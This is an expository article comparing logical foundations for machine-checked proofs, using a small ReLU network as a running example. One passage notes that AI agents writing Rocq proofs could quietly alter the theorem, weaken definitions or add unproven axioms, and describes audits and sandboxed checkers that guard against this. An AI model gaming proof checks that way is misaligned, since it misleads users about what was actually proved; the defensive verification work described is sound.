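# Choosing logical foundations for machine-checked proofs about AI systems

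## What does a machine-checked proof establish, and where does the foundation enter?

A proof assistant is software that checks whether proofs written in a formal language follow fixed rules. People or programs write the definitions, statements and proofs. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to settle doubts about very long arguments, such as the proof of the Kepler conjecture on how densely equal balls can fill space. Engineers have used them to verify compilers, operating systems and hardware. More recently, researchers have used them to prove properties of neural networks and to check proofs written by language models.

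The fixed rules are the assistant's foundation. Avigad (2021), in *Foundations*, defines a formal foundation as the deductive system used to judge whether the assistant's implementation is correct. The foundation supplies a language for defining objects and making claims about them, and it determines which steps count as proof. Most assistants use a foundation from one of three families. In set theory, every object is a set. In simple type theory, also known as higher-order logic or HOL, every expression has a type, such as "real number". In dependent type theory, a type can mention a value, as in "vector of length 2". Avigad wants a foundation to be simple, so that programmers can implement it correctly, and expressive, so that users can write mathematics in it naturally. He thinks the trade-off between the two is unavoidable.

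A successful check establishes only that a formal statement follows from the foundation's axioms and rules, given the definitions in the file and in the libraries it imports. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mathematics done with language models, stresses that acceptance leaves open whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a library defines an operation `mul` and proves that `mul x y = mul y x` for all integers. If the library mistakenly defines `mul` as something other than multiplication, the proof still checks, but the theorem is not about multiplication.

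### A small network

A feed-forward neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and passes it through a sequence of layers, with no loops back. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant, the bias. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, a framework for neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, write this linear step as

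$$\mathrm{Linear}_{W,b}(x)_i = b_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

A nonlinear function is then applied to each result. The most common is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear step. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Once it stops, they are fixed numbers, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function.

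The network below has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Its weights are all 1 or −1 and its biases are zero. The claim to prove is that $f$ is at most 1 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

$$\forall x_1, x_2 \in \mathbb{R},\quad 0 \le x_1 \le 1 \;\wedge\; 0 \le x_2 \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1, x_2) \le 1 .$$

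The claim can be proved on paper in two lines. At most one of $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ is positive, so $f(x_1,x_2) = |x_1 - x_2|$, and two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. The network was constructed by hand rather than trained, and the claim is easy to verify without a computer, but the example is useful because it contains real numbers, a maximum, a vector of inputs and a "for all" over infinitely many points, which every foundation has to handle somehow.

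### From script to kernel

Users rarely write a formal proof in full. In Lean, the user would state the claim and then write a short script that splits the proof into the cases $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_2 \le x_1$, simplifies the two maxima in each case, and finishes with a procedure for linear inequalities. These commands are tactics, small programs that construct pieces of a proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what happens next. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, and macro expansion replaces convenient notation with more basic notation. Elaboration then translates the result into Lean's core language, which leaves nothing implicit. For instance, the elaborator works out that the minus sign in $x_1 - x_2$ means subtraction of real numbers and that the 1 in the claim is the real number 1. It also runs the tactics, which produce a proof term, one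 large expression that records the entire argument.

The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that alone determines whether a proof is accepted, runs only then. Lean's kernel is a C++ program that checks terms of the core language. It does not search for proofs or fill in missing pieces. It also has no separate termination check for recursive functions, because the elaborator must already have rewritten recursive definitions in a form that guarantees termination.

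This division of labour lets users add elaborate automation without much worry. If a buggy tactic builds a bad term, the kernel rejects it. The user loses some time and the theorem stays unproved. The same happens if a language model produces the bad term.

### Two ways to build a kernel

Lean's kernel is a type checker. In dependent type theory, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying this function to a proof of some other statement C is a type error, like passing a word to a function that expects a number. Checking a proof therefore means checking the type of one expression, which can be enormous. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda work on the same principle.

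Because the whole proof is stored as data, anyone can check it again with different software. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) uses "de Bruijn criterion" to mean storing the low-level proof in full so that an independent program can check it later. Lean's kernel has independent re-implementations in Rust and in Lean itself.

The other design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) recount in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that Milner's early experiments kept running out of memory because stored proofs took up so much of it. He solved this by not storing proofs. He wrote the system in ML, a programming language that supports abstract types, whose values a program can create only through a fixed set of functions. He declared an abstract type `thm`, for theorems, with the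 logic's inference rules as its only constructors. One such rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". It raises an error on any other input.

A tactic in this design takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals, together with a function that should later assemble the theorem from the solved subgoals. The function may fail, but it cannot produce a theorem that hasn't been proved, because it too must use the inference rules. According to the 1979 preface to Edinburgh LCF, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012), "all values of type thm must be theorems", however complicated the surrounding procedures. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light all descend from Edinburgh LCF.

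After checking a proof, Lean leaves a term that a second checker can examine. HOL Light ordinarily leaves only a theorem in memory, so a sceptic would have to re-run the script or repeat the proof in another system. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), for example, reports a second verification of the main statement in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant for the same logic.

The kernels also differ greatly in size. HOL Light's is a few hundred lines long. Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, put Coq's at around 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus around 10,000 lines of C for a virtual machine that speeds up computation during checking. Some of the gap comes from the logic, since Coq's kernel has to handle inductive types and a hierarchy of type levels that simple type theory doesn't have, but the virtual machine is an engineering decision. Size also matters for verifying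 the kernel itself. By Sozeau's account, only the HOL family had a fully verified implementation in 2021, and *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) still cites Candle, a certified kernel for HOL Light, as the existing example in higher-order logic.

The LCF design can be used with foundations other than simple type theory. Isabelle, for example, began as an LCF-style assistant for a constructive dependent type theory.

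### Foundation, assistant, library, automation

People often say "Lean" or "Isabelle" when they mean one of four separate things. Isabelle is an assistant that has hosted several foundations, including constructive type theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and higher-order logic. Isabelle/HOL is Isabelle with higher-order logic. HOL4 and HOL Light are different assistants that use essentially the same foundation.

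A library is a collection of definitions and theorems that earlier users have checked with the kernel. Lean's main mathematical library is Mathlib. Libraries can be much larger than the software that checks them. Paulson and colleagues report that the Isabelle distribution grew from 324 kilobytes in 1986 to 133 megabytes in 2019, much of it proof libraries.

Automation means tools that find proofs for the user. Isabelle's Sledgehammer, for example, picks out facts that look relevant, sends them to external theorem provers and tries to rebuild any proof they find inside Isabelle. Jiang and colleagues treat automation as a separate axis from the logical foundation. They warn against labelling a system "high" or "medium" in automation, because the level depends on the theory, the libraries, the external tools and the time allowed.

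In the running example, the foundation determines whether "vector of length 2" can be a type. The library determines whether the real numbers and the basic facts about $\max$ are ready to use, and whether the last inequality takes one line or twenty depends mostly on the automation. So when a team reports that a verification went quickly in Lean, or slowly in Rocq, the report is weak evidence about dependent type theory itself, because the speed reflects all three.

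### Two verification tasks

"Machine-checked proofs about AI" can mean proofs of theorems about a learned system, like the bound on $f$, or AI-written proofs of theorems on any subject, and the two present different difficulties.

Theorems about trained networks tend to state that if an input satisfies a condition $P$, the network's output satisfies a condition $Q$. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) writes this as $P(x)$ implies $Q(f(x))$ for every $x$. Its example from practice is ACAS Xu, a benchmark network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which takes five measurements of an intruding aircraft and outputs one of five advisories. One required property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

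Specialised programs can often settle such claims, and some of them emit a certificate, data from which a trusted checker can confirm the answer. It is harder to ensure that the $f$ in the theorem is the network that somebody will run. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that current verifiers work on an exported copy of the network in the ONNX file format, which has no formal semantics. The ONNX documentation explains the convolution operator, a standard building block of image networks, in a single sentence. George and colleagues list ordinary ways in which the copy can differ from the original: a different padding convention at the edge of an image, a different attention mask, or two axes of an array in the wrong order. A proof about the wrong variant is still valid, but it does not apply to the network in use.

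When an AI writes the proof, the risk comes from the AI, even if the subject has nothing to do with AI and the definitions are old and well tested. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) is a system in which language-model agents write Rocq proofs about real-time scheduling. An agent could change the theorem statement, weaken a definition or add an unproven axiom, so the system's audit checks whether the lemma is still the one the user posed and whether the proof establishes it.

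The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which is a sensible default because the person checking cannot tell a shortcut from an honest mistake. For high-risk cases, the manual advises the user to write the statement in a trusted file. The comparator tool then builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through one or more checkers and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

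The tasks can coincide. If a language model writes the proof that $f \le 1$, the reader has to worry about both the formal model of the network and the language model itself.

### What the reader has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what its reader takes it to mean. Sozeau splits it into a theory part, the mathematical foundations, and a code part, their implementation. ammkrn, in *Trust*, a page on what users of Lean rely on, passes on a finer breakdown by Mario Carneiro. Applied to the running example, with the statement and the model of the network added at the top, the list looks like this:

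1. The statement. The formal text must really express "at most 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1". A slip in the conditions could make the theorem weaker than it looks, or empty if no inputs satisfy them.
2. The model of the network. The formula for $f$ must match the deployed network in its weights and in the order of its inputs. It must also match in its arithmetic, and here there is already a gap, because the theorem concerns real numbers while computers round.
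3. The foundation. If its axioms contradicted each other, it would prove $f \le 1$ and the opposite alike. Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can see whether a proof uses anything beyond the three standard ones.
4. The kernel. A fault here can let a false statement through, and Sozeau wrote in 2021 that users reported such faults in Coq at least once a year. Running several independent checkers helps, since a bad proof then has to get past all of them.
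5. The compiler. Some compiler or interpreter stands behind the kernel itself. If somebody also runs $f$ as a compiled Lean program, the compiler that produced that program joins the list, although the proof about $f$ does not need it. The same happens when a proof takes the result of a compiled computation as an axiom, which Lean permits because it is much faster.
6. The operating system and the hardware, which have to run all of this without error.

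The list doesn't include tactics or the author of the proof, human or machine. A bug in how the elaborator builds a proof does no harm, but the elaborator also translates the statement, and a reader who looks only at the source text relies on that translation. ammkrn adds that users who don't export their proofs to an external checker also trust the parts of Lean outside the kernel.

The list of trusted components therefore depends on the question. *ProsaBuddy* counts only the Rocq kernel when the question is whether a given term proves a given formal statement. When the question is whether a file that an AI agent has edited still proves the lemma the user asked for, it adds the Rocq compiler, the permitted tactics, the trusted libraries, a plugin that reads the file's syntax tree and the auditing script itself.

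## How do set theory, simple type theory and dependent type theory differ?

On paper, "$f$ is at most 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1" needs no further explanation. A proof assistant first needs rules for what sort of object $f$ is, what it means to apply $f$ to two numbers, what happens when someone applies it to something else, and when two expressions count as equal. Set theory, simple type theory and dependent type theory have different rules for these, and the choice between them determines which mistakes the software catches before anyone begins a proof.

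### Set theory

In Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), every object is a set, and the only primitive relation is membership, written $\in$. ZF is built on first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Both quantifiers range over all sets. Most of the axioms are rules for forming sets. Avigad lists axioms that give an empty set, a set $\{x, y\}$ for any $x$ and $y$, the union of a set of sets, the set of all subsets of a set, and an infinite set. Separation gives the set of all members of a given set that satisfy some formula, and replacement gives the set of values of a definable function on a given set. Two sets with the same members are equal, by the axiom of extensionality. ZFC adds the axiom of choice.

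Separation has to start from a given set. Otherwise one could form the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it was not.

Set theory defines pairs and functions as sets rather than taking them as primitive. *Set Theory for Verification* (Paulson, 2000) describes how this is done in Isabelle/ZF. The ordered pair $\langle a, b\rangle$ is the set $\{\{a\}, \{a, b\}\}$. A function from $A$ to $B$ is a set of pairs with exactly one pair $\langle x, y\rangle$ for each $x$ in $A$. Applying $f$ to $a$, written $\mathrm{app}(f, a)$ here, means taking the unique $y$ for which $\langle a, y\rangle \in f$. When no such $y$ exists, Paulson's definition yields the empty set, because every term in first-order logic must denote something.

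With the real numbers and their arithmetic already in place, the running example takes three lines:

$$\mathrm{ReLU} = \{\langle x, \max(0, x)\rangle : x \in \mathbb{R}\}$$

$$f = \{\langle\langle x_1, x_2\rangle,\ \mathrm{app}(\mathrm{ReLU}, x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{app}(\mathrm{ReLU}, x_2 - x_1)\rangle : x_1, x_2 \in \mathbb{R}\}$$

$$\forall x_1 \forall x_2.\ x_1, x_2 \in \mathbb{R} \wedge 0 \le x_1 \le 1 \wedge 0 \le x_2 \le 1 \rightarrow \mathrm{app}(f, \langle x_1, x_2\rangle) \le 1$$

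The first line makes ReLU an infinite set of pairs. The second does the same for $f$, whose arguments are themselves pairs. The third quantifies over all sets, so it needs the condition that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are real numbers.

In set theory, the checker can reject only syntax errors before the proof starts, such as a missing bracket or a membership sign with nothing to its right. The formula $1 \in f$ is well formed because 1 and $f$ are both sets, and its truth depends on the encoding of the number 1. Paulson gives $2 \in 3$ and $\{a\} \in \langle a, b\rangle$ as examples of strange theorems that ZF proves.

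A more likely mistake would be to forget the second input and write $\mathrm{app}(f, x_1) \le 1$. Unless $x_1$ is a pair, $\mathrm{app}(f, x_1)$ is the empty set. If the encoding also represents the real number zero as the empty set, the formula becomes $0 \le 1$. The checker would accept a proof of this, even though the theorem doesn't depend on what the network computes.

The lack of types also adds work inside proofs. To use a fact about subtracting real numbers, the prover first has to show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are real numbers. Paulson reports that such extra steps, along with the larger number of well-formed terms, make set theory harder to automate than type theory. In return, the user gets more flexibility. In Mizar, for example, the natural numbers are a subset of the reals, so the natural number 2 and the real number 2 are the same object.

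Mizar and Metamath extend set theory with universes, which are sets large enough that the usual constructions, applied to their members, never produce anything outside them. Isabelle/ZF works from the ZF axioms. Megalodon and Lisa are newer systems that are also based on set theory. Mizar also adds a layer of types on top of its sets, so its software catches some mistakes that its axioms would allow.

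### Simple type theory

Simple type theory starts with a few basic types, such as the type of truth values, and builds all other types as function types. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are types, then $\alpha \to \beta$ is the type of functions from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. Every term has a type, and is either a variable, a constant, an application $t\,s$ of a function to an argument, or an abstraction $\lambda x.\,t$, which denotes the function that maps $x$ to $t$. A formula is a term whose type is the type of truth values. A set of real numbers is a function from reals to truth values that returns "true" exactly for the set's members. Users can quantify over functions and sets as easily as over numbers, which is why simple type theory is also called "higher-order logic".

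HOL Light shows how little machinery this needs. Avigad describes John Harrison's design, in which equality is primitive and the logical symbols are abbreviations. "For all $x$, $P$", for instance, abbreviates the equation

$$(\lambda x.\,P) = (\lambda x.\,\top),$$

where $\top$ stands for "true". In other words, $P$ holds everywhere if the function that takes $x$ to the truth value of $P$ equals the function that always returns "true".

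Most of the rules concern equality. Equality is reflexive and transitive, and application and abstraction preserve it. Applying $\lambda x.\,t$ to $s$ gives $t$ with $s$ in place of $x$. Functions that agree on every input are equal, a principle called extensionality. Three more rules handle assumptions and the equality of truth values. Harrison adds one axiom for an infinite type and another for a choice operator, which picks an object satisfying a condition if there is one. The law of excluded middle, "$P$ or not $P$", follows from choice and extensionality by Radu Diaconescu's argument.

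To define a new type, the user proves that some subset of an existing type has at least one member, and the system introduces a type whose elements correspond to the members of that subset. Libraries define the natural numbers, the integers and the reals this way.

In Isabelle/HOL the running example looks like this:

```
definition relu :: "real ⇒ real" where
  "relu x = max 0 x"

fun f :: "real × real ⇒ real" where
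  "f (x1, x2) = relu (x1 - x2) + relu (x2 - x1)"

lemma "∀x1 x2. 0 ≤ x1 ∧ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ∧ x2 ≤ 1
         ⟶ f (x1, x2) ≤ 1"
```

The first definition declares a function from reals to reals, and the second a function from pairs of reals to reals. The lemma has no type annotations for `x1` and `x2` because Isabelle infers from the type of `f` that they are real numbers.

Now "1 is a member of `f`" is a type error, because membership needs a set on the right and `f` is a function from pairs to reals. `f x1` and `f (x1, x2, x3)` are also type errors, because they apply `f` to one number and three numbers instead of a pair. The user sees an error message immediately. However, type checking doesn't catch a forgotten condition or a wrong bound, since "at most 2" has the same type as "at most 1".

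Every function in this logic is total, so division by zero must have some value. Avigad describes four options. The library can fix a convenient value such as $x/0 = 0$, use a value about which nobody can prove anything specific, return a special result that means "undefined", or restrict the function to arguments for which it makes sense. HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL take the first option. Paulson admits in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) that some people find this convention shocking. It is consistent, but anyone reading a theorem that involves division has to know about it.

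A harder limit is that types cannot mention values. There are types of lists and pairs, but no type of vectors of length $n$ where $n$ is a natural number. Paulson recounts Harrison's workaround, which makes $n$ a type with the required number of elements and represents a vector as a function from $n$ to the reals. Since a type variable can stand for any type, one theorem can then cover all dimensions. Harrison's library for HOL Light uses this encoding for a large body of analysis, including the Cauchy integral theorem and the Jordan curve theorem. Its drawbacks are that adding two dimensions means forming the sum of two types, which Paulson concedes gets ugly, and that the real line has to appear as $\mathbb{R}^1$ before the topological theorems apply to it.

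Isabelle/HOL offers a second route, type classes. A class is a list of operations and laws, and a type can be added to it once a user has proved the laws for that type. A theorem about the class of Euclidean spaces then applies to the reals and the complex numbers, so users don't have to rewrite them as vectors.

### Dependent type theory

Dependent type theory has only one kind of expression, which includes both terms and types. The kernel checks three sorts of judgement: that a list of variable declarations is well-formed, that an expression $t$ has type $\alpha$ (written $t : \alpha$), and that two expressions are definitionally equal (written $s \equiv t$).

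Ordinary function types become a special case of the dependent product, or Pi type, $\Pi x{:}\alpha.\ \beta(x)$. A function of this type takes an argument $x$ of type $\alpha$ and returns a result whose type $\beta(x)$ may depend on $x$. Take a function `zeros` that receives a number $n$ and returns the vector of $n$ zeros. Its type is $\Pi n{:}\mathbb{N}.\ \mathrm{Vec}\,n$, so `zeros 2` has type $\mathrm{Vec}\,2$ and `zeros 7` has type $\mathrm{Vec}\,7$. The rules are short:

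$$\frac{x : \alpha \ \vdash\ t : \beta(x)}{\lambda x.\,t \,:\, \Pi x{:}\alpha.\ \beta(x)} \qquad\qquad \frac{t : \Pi x{:}\alpha.\ \beta(x) \quad\ a : \alpha}{t\,a : \beta(a)}$$

Under the first rule, an expression of type $\beta(x)$ for an arbitrary $x$ gives a function. Under the second, applying the function to $a$ gives a result of type $\beta(a)$. When $\beta$ does not depend on $x$, the Pi type is $\alpha \to \beta$.

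The same construction also expresses "for all", because statements are types and proofs are terms. A proof of $\forall x.\,P(x)$ is a function that takes any $a$ and returns a proof of $P(a)$. *Type inference in mathematics* (Avigad, 2012) gives the example of `leq_trans`, the theorem that $x \le y$ and $y \le z$ imply $x \le z$. This theorem is a function that takes the numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, a proof of $x \le y$ and a proof of $y \le z$, and returns a proof of $x \le z$. Given only the three numbers, it returns a proof of the implication for those numbers.

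Here is the running example in Lean, with the statement but not its proof:

```
noncomputable section

def relu (x : ℝ) : ℝ := max 0 x

def f (x : Fin 2 → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  relu (x 0 - x 1) + relu (x 1 - x 0)

theorem f_le_one : ∀ x : Fin 2 → ℝ,
    (∀ i, 0 ≤ x i ∧ x i ≤ 1) → f x ≤ 1
```

The opening line allows definitions that Lean cannot turn into runnable code, which are common with exact real numbers. `Fin 2` is the type of natural numbers below 2, so `x` is a vector whose entries are `x 0` and `x 1` (Lean counts from zero). The theorem's condition covers every position `i`, so it would be written the same way for a vector with a thousand entries. The theorem's statement is a function type. Given a vector `v` and a proof `h` that its entries lie between 0 and 1, the term `f_le_one v h` is a proof of `f v ≤ 1`.

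Like Isabelle, Lean rejects "1 is a member of `f`". It also rejects `f y` when `y` has three entries, or when `y` has `n` entries and `n` is a variable that might not be 2. The two-input version in Isabelle/HOL catches the three-entry mistake too. Dependent types add the option of making the length an ordinary number, which a program can compute and a theorem can quantify over.

#### Universes and propositions

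If types are expressions, they need types too. A type of all types that contains itself leads to a contradiction, so Lean, Rocq and Agda use a hierarchy of universes, $\mathrm{Type}_0 : \mathrm{Type}_1 : \mathrm{Type}_2$ and so on. The type of natural numbers is in $\mathrm{Type}_0$. The type of all groups whose elements form a type in $\mathrm{Type}_0$ is in $\mathrm{Type}_1$. Users seldom write the levels, because the software infers them.

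Lean and Rocq also have a separate universe, called Prop, for statements. Quantifying a statement over a type from any universe still gives a statement in Prop. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, which is called proof irrelevance. For example, an element of `Fin 2` is a number together with a proof that the number is below 2. Without proof irrelevance, showing that two elements are equal would require comparing their proofs as well as their numbers.

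In dependent type theory, division can have the type $\Pi x, y{:}\mathbb{R}.\ (y \neq 0) \to \mathbb{R}$. It then takes two numbers and a proof that the second isn't zero, so nobody can write $x/0$. But every division then needs such a proof, and Lean's Mathlib uses the convention $x/0 = 0$ instead.

### Equality by computation

The third judgement, definitional equality, causes the most difficulty with dependent types. Suppose a term has type $\mathrm{Vec}(1+1)$ and a function expects $\mathrm{Vec}\,2$. The types look different, so the kernel has to compute $1+1$ before it can accept the application, but the user doesn't have to write a proof. Computation isn't enough for most mathematical equations, so the user has to prove them as ordinary equations, also called propositional equalities.

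Which equations computation can settle depends on how someone wrote the definitions. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number:

$$m + 0 \equiv m, \qquad m + \mathrm{succ}(n) \equiv \mathrm{succ}(m + n),$$

where $\mathrm{succ}(n)$ is the number after $n$. So $n + 0$ and $n$ are definitionally equal. But $0 + n$ is stuck while $n$ is a variable, because neither rule applies, and $0 + n = n$ needs a proof by induction. Recursion on the first number would swap the two cases. Paulson traces his disenchantment with dependent types to exactly this asymmetry, which arrived when the field moved to the stricter treatment of equality.

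Vectors make the trouble concrete. Let $v$ have type $\mathrm{Vec}(m+n)$, and let $g$ be a function that expects $\mathrm{Vec}(n+m)$. If $m$ is 2 and $n$ is 3, both lengths compute to 5 and $g\,v$ is fine. If $m$ and $n$ are variables, neither sum computes to the other, and the checker rejects $g\,v$. A library theorem $e : m + n = n + m$ doesn't change that by itself. The user has to apply a rule that moves an object along an equation:

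$$\frac{e : a = b \qquad h : \gamma(a)}{\mathrm{subst}\;e\;h : \gamma(b)}$$

If $\gamma$ is Vec, the term $\mathrm{subst}\;e\;v$ has type $\mathrm{Vec}(n+m)$, and $g$ accepts it. Such a term, called a cast, changes the type but not the entries. It remains in the expression, so we have to handle it in later theorems.

Sometimes one cannot even state a fact without a cast. Reversing two joined vectors gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the opposite order:

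$$\mathrm{rev}(v \mathbin{+\!\!+} w) = \mathrm{rev}(w) \mathbin{+\!\!+} \mathrm{rev}(v).$$

If $v$ has length $m$ and $w$ has length $n$, the left side has type $\mathrm{Vec}(m+n)$ and the right side has type $\mathrm{Vec}(n+m)$, so the equation is a type error. One remedy is to insert a cast on one side and carry it through the proof. Another is to use plain lists, whose type does not include length, and prove facts about length separately. Using lists is often easier, but it loses the automatic length checking that was the reason for using vectors.

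The problem does not arise in set theory, because $m+n$ and $n+m$ are the same number, so $\mathbb{R}^{m+n}$ and $\mathbb{R}^{n+m}$ are the same set. Simple type theory avoids it only if lengths are kept out of the types. Under Harrison's encoding, the sum of the types $m$ and $n$ is a different type from the sum of $n$ and $m$, so the user needs an explicit function to convert between them. The problem comes from putting arithmetic into types, which dependent type theory encourages and Harrison's encoding simulates.

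A checker can instead treat any two provably equal expressions as interchangeable, as Nuprl and PVS do, according to Avigad. But proving an equation can require arbitrary mathematics, so no algorithm can then decide whether an expression has a given type, and the user may have to supply proofs during type checking. Lean, Rocq and Agda keep type checking mechanical and leave the casts to the user.

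Homotopy type theory changes equality more radically. Its univalence axiom makes equivalent types equal, so a theorem about one structure transfers to any equivalent one. Cubical type theory changes the rules so that proofs using univalence can be evaluated. Nobody appears to have used either theory to verify an AI system.

### Are the richer types worth it?

Avigad presents the choice as a series of trade-offs. In a typed system, a user who states $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$ for integers need not specify which addition is meant, and the software infers without proof that $(x+y)\cdot x$ is an integer. But typed systems distinguish the natural number 2, the integer 2 and the real number 2, which mathematicians regard as one thing. Avigad finds this disappointing but thinks set theory only postpones the problem. Set theory can define the integers as a subset of the reals, but the quaternions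 and the $p$-adic numbers for every prime $p$ also contain a 2, and these can't all be the same set. Typed systems can at least insert conversions between number systems automatically.

He objects that simple type theory does not allow types to be treated as objects. One cannot even state in it that a type with two elements exists. One can define a category, but cannot then apply the definition to the category of groups. The ring of integers modulo $n$ and the space of $m \times n$ matrices do not fit naturally either, because both depend on numbers. These limits do not affect the claim about $f$, which has two inputs and fixed weights, but they start to matter when a theorem covers networks of every width.

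Paulson defends simple type theory on two grounds. First, much can be derived from its few axioms. Isabelle/HOL derives recursion, pattern matching, quotients and inductive definitions from Church's original axioms, whereas dependent systems generally extend the calculus to get them. Second, simpler logics are easier to automate. In 2018 Isabelle/HOL came with over 2,800 rewrite rules (equations for simplifying expressions), and a single command could apply all of them, while the rewriting tactics of Coq (now Rocq) applied one rule that the user had to name. Paulson also points to Coquelicot, a Coq library for real analysis, whose developers avoided the standard library's dependently typed integrals and derivatives because they found them cumbersome.

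The rewriting comparison only partly reflects the difference between the logics. Paulson noted that Lean, which he described as implementing the same calculus as Coq, had just acquired strong simplification, so Coq's tactics reflected the software of the time at least as much as the logic. Casts are a better argument. If a tool replaces $m+n$ by $n+m$ inside an expression that contains a vector of length $m+n$, the result may no longer have a type, and the logic causes this however good the tool is. Paulson calls higher-order logic less expressive than the other two and doesn't claim it is the best foundation. He would like proofs to move between systems so that the choice matters less.

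The case for dependent types rests on having one language for programs and proofs. Avigad sets it out after a sabbatical year with the Mathematical Components group, which used Coq to verify a major theorem about finite groups. In Coq every term is also a computational object: a term of type "natural number" with no free variables or added axioms reduces to a numeral. Consider the type

$$\Pi x{:}\mathbb{N}.\ \Sigma y{:}\mathbb{N}.\ (x \le y) \times \mathrm{Prime}\,y,$$

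where $\Sigma$ forms pairs whose second part may depend on the first. A term of this type proves that there are primes beyond every number. It is also a program that takes $x$ and returns such a prime with evidence that the answer is right. The programmer writes the function, its specification and its proof in one notation, and one kernel checks them all.

This convenience has limits. The axiom of choice breaks the computational reading, and the Lean version of $f$ above is a mathematical definition that can't be run. Programs also don't need dependent types. Avigad observes that classical systems can extract code from definitions that are concrete enough, and he regards the association of simple types with classical mathematics and dependent types with constructive mathematics as mainly a historical accident.

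Miller (2026), in *Proof Theory and Dependent Type Theory*, criticizes a different design choice, representing proofs as typed terms. In his view, choosing a dependent type theory usually means choosing both a logic and a form of proof at once. Proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects, keeps these choices separate. Miller would build proof assistants on the sequent calculus, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. Its steps act on sequents, which have the form $\Gamma \vdash C$ and mean that $C$ follows from the assumptions $\Gamma$.

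Some of Miller's six topics concern complications, such as universe levels and proof irrelevance, that he thinks a designer can avoid by not encoding proofs as dependently typed terms. Another is classical logic, which Gentzen's calculus handles in the same way as constructive logic, while dependent systems add excluded middle as an axiom. He also wants kernels that can search. For example, when a proof step relies on the goal $A$ already being among the assumptions, the stored proof could name the assumption, which takes space but makes checking direct, or it could omit the name and leave the checker to find the assumption. Miller would let designers choose between smaller proofs and faster checking, and he accepts that search makes the trusted kernel more complex.

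His most developed topic is bound variables, such as the $x$ in $\lambda x.\,x$. The claim that $\lambda x.\,x$ and $\lambda x.\,w$ differ for every $w$ is true if the expressions are pieces of syntax, because no legitimate substitution for $w$ turns one into the other. The claim can fail if they denote functions, because on a type with only one element the identity and a constant function are the same. Abella, a proof assistant built on these principles, has an additional quantifier for reasoning about expressions as syntax.

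Abella's successes have been in studying programming languages and formal models of communicating processes. Miller concedes that dependent type theory has mature implementations, wide adoption and good support for automated inference, and that no major proof assistant follows his approach. His argument is about design, and he gives no measurements. Claims about trained networks contain few bound variables and a lot of arithmetic, so his point about the trade-off between proof size and search is the most likely to apply to them.

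### A quarter of a million lines in higher-order logic

Simple type theory has supported at least one large industrial proof, that of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon Web Services announced at its 2025 re:Invent conference. The engine is a hypervisor component that allocates a machine's resources to customers and keeps their data apart. Amazon's article *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the formal proof, written in the proof assistant of the same name, is a quarter of a million lines long and that an ordinary laptop checks it in half an hour.

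Much of that length consists of specifications of the Graviton5 processor's architecture, the Rust code of the calls into the hypervisor, what those calls should do, and the security properties the team wanted to prove. The team configured Isabelle's parser to read a substantial part of Rust, then built separation logic on top of higher-order logic. Separation logic is a specialised logic for programs that work on shared resources. The team also wrote its own proof automation to use alongside Isabelle's, and used Isabelle to generate executable code from the specifications for conformance tests.

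Amazon says it chose Isabelle/HOL for its expressiveness, automation, readable proofs and scalability. These reasons and the figures come from Amazon itself, and the article doesn't compare the effort with a Lean or Rocq version. Still, the project shows that a team can add missing expressiveness to simple type theory as a library, without a richer foundation. The project has a precedent in seL4, an operating-system kernel whose Isabelle proof was about the same size when its developers first announced it. Both proofs concern conventional software, where the hard parts are memory and permissions. A neural network raises different problems, above all real arithmetic and arrays of many shapes.

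### Two related approaches

ACL2 gives up more expressiveness than HOL in exchange for automation. Its logic has no quantifiers and resembles primitive recursive arithmetic, a system of equations about functions defined by recursion from zero and successor. Avigad notes that ACL2's induction principle nevertheless makes it slightly stronger than first-order arithmetic. Definitions in ACL2 are Lisp programs, so users can run their models as well as reason about them. Imandra applies similar ideas to a functional subset of the programming language OCaml.

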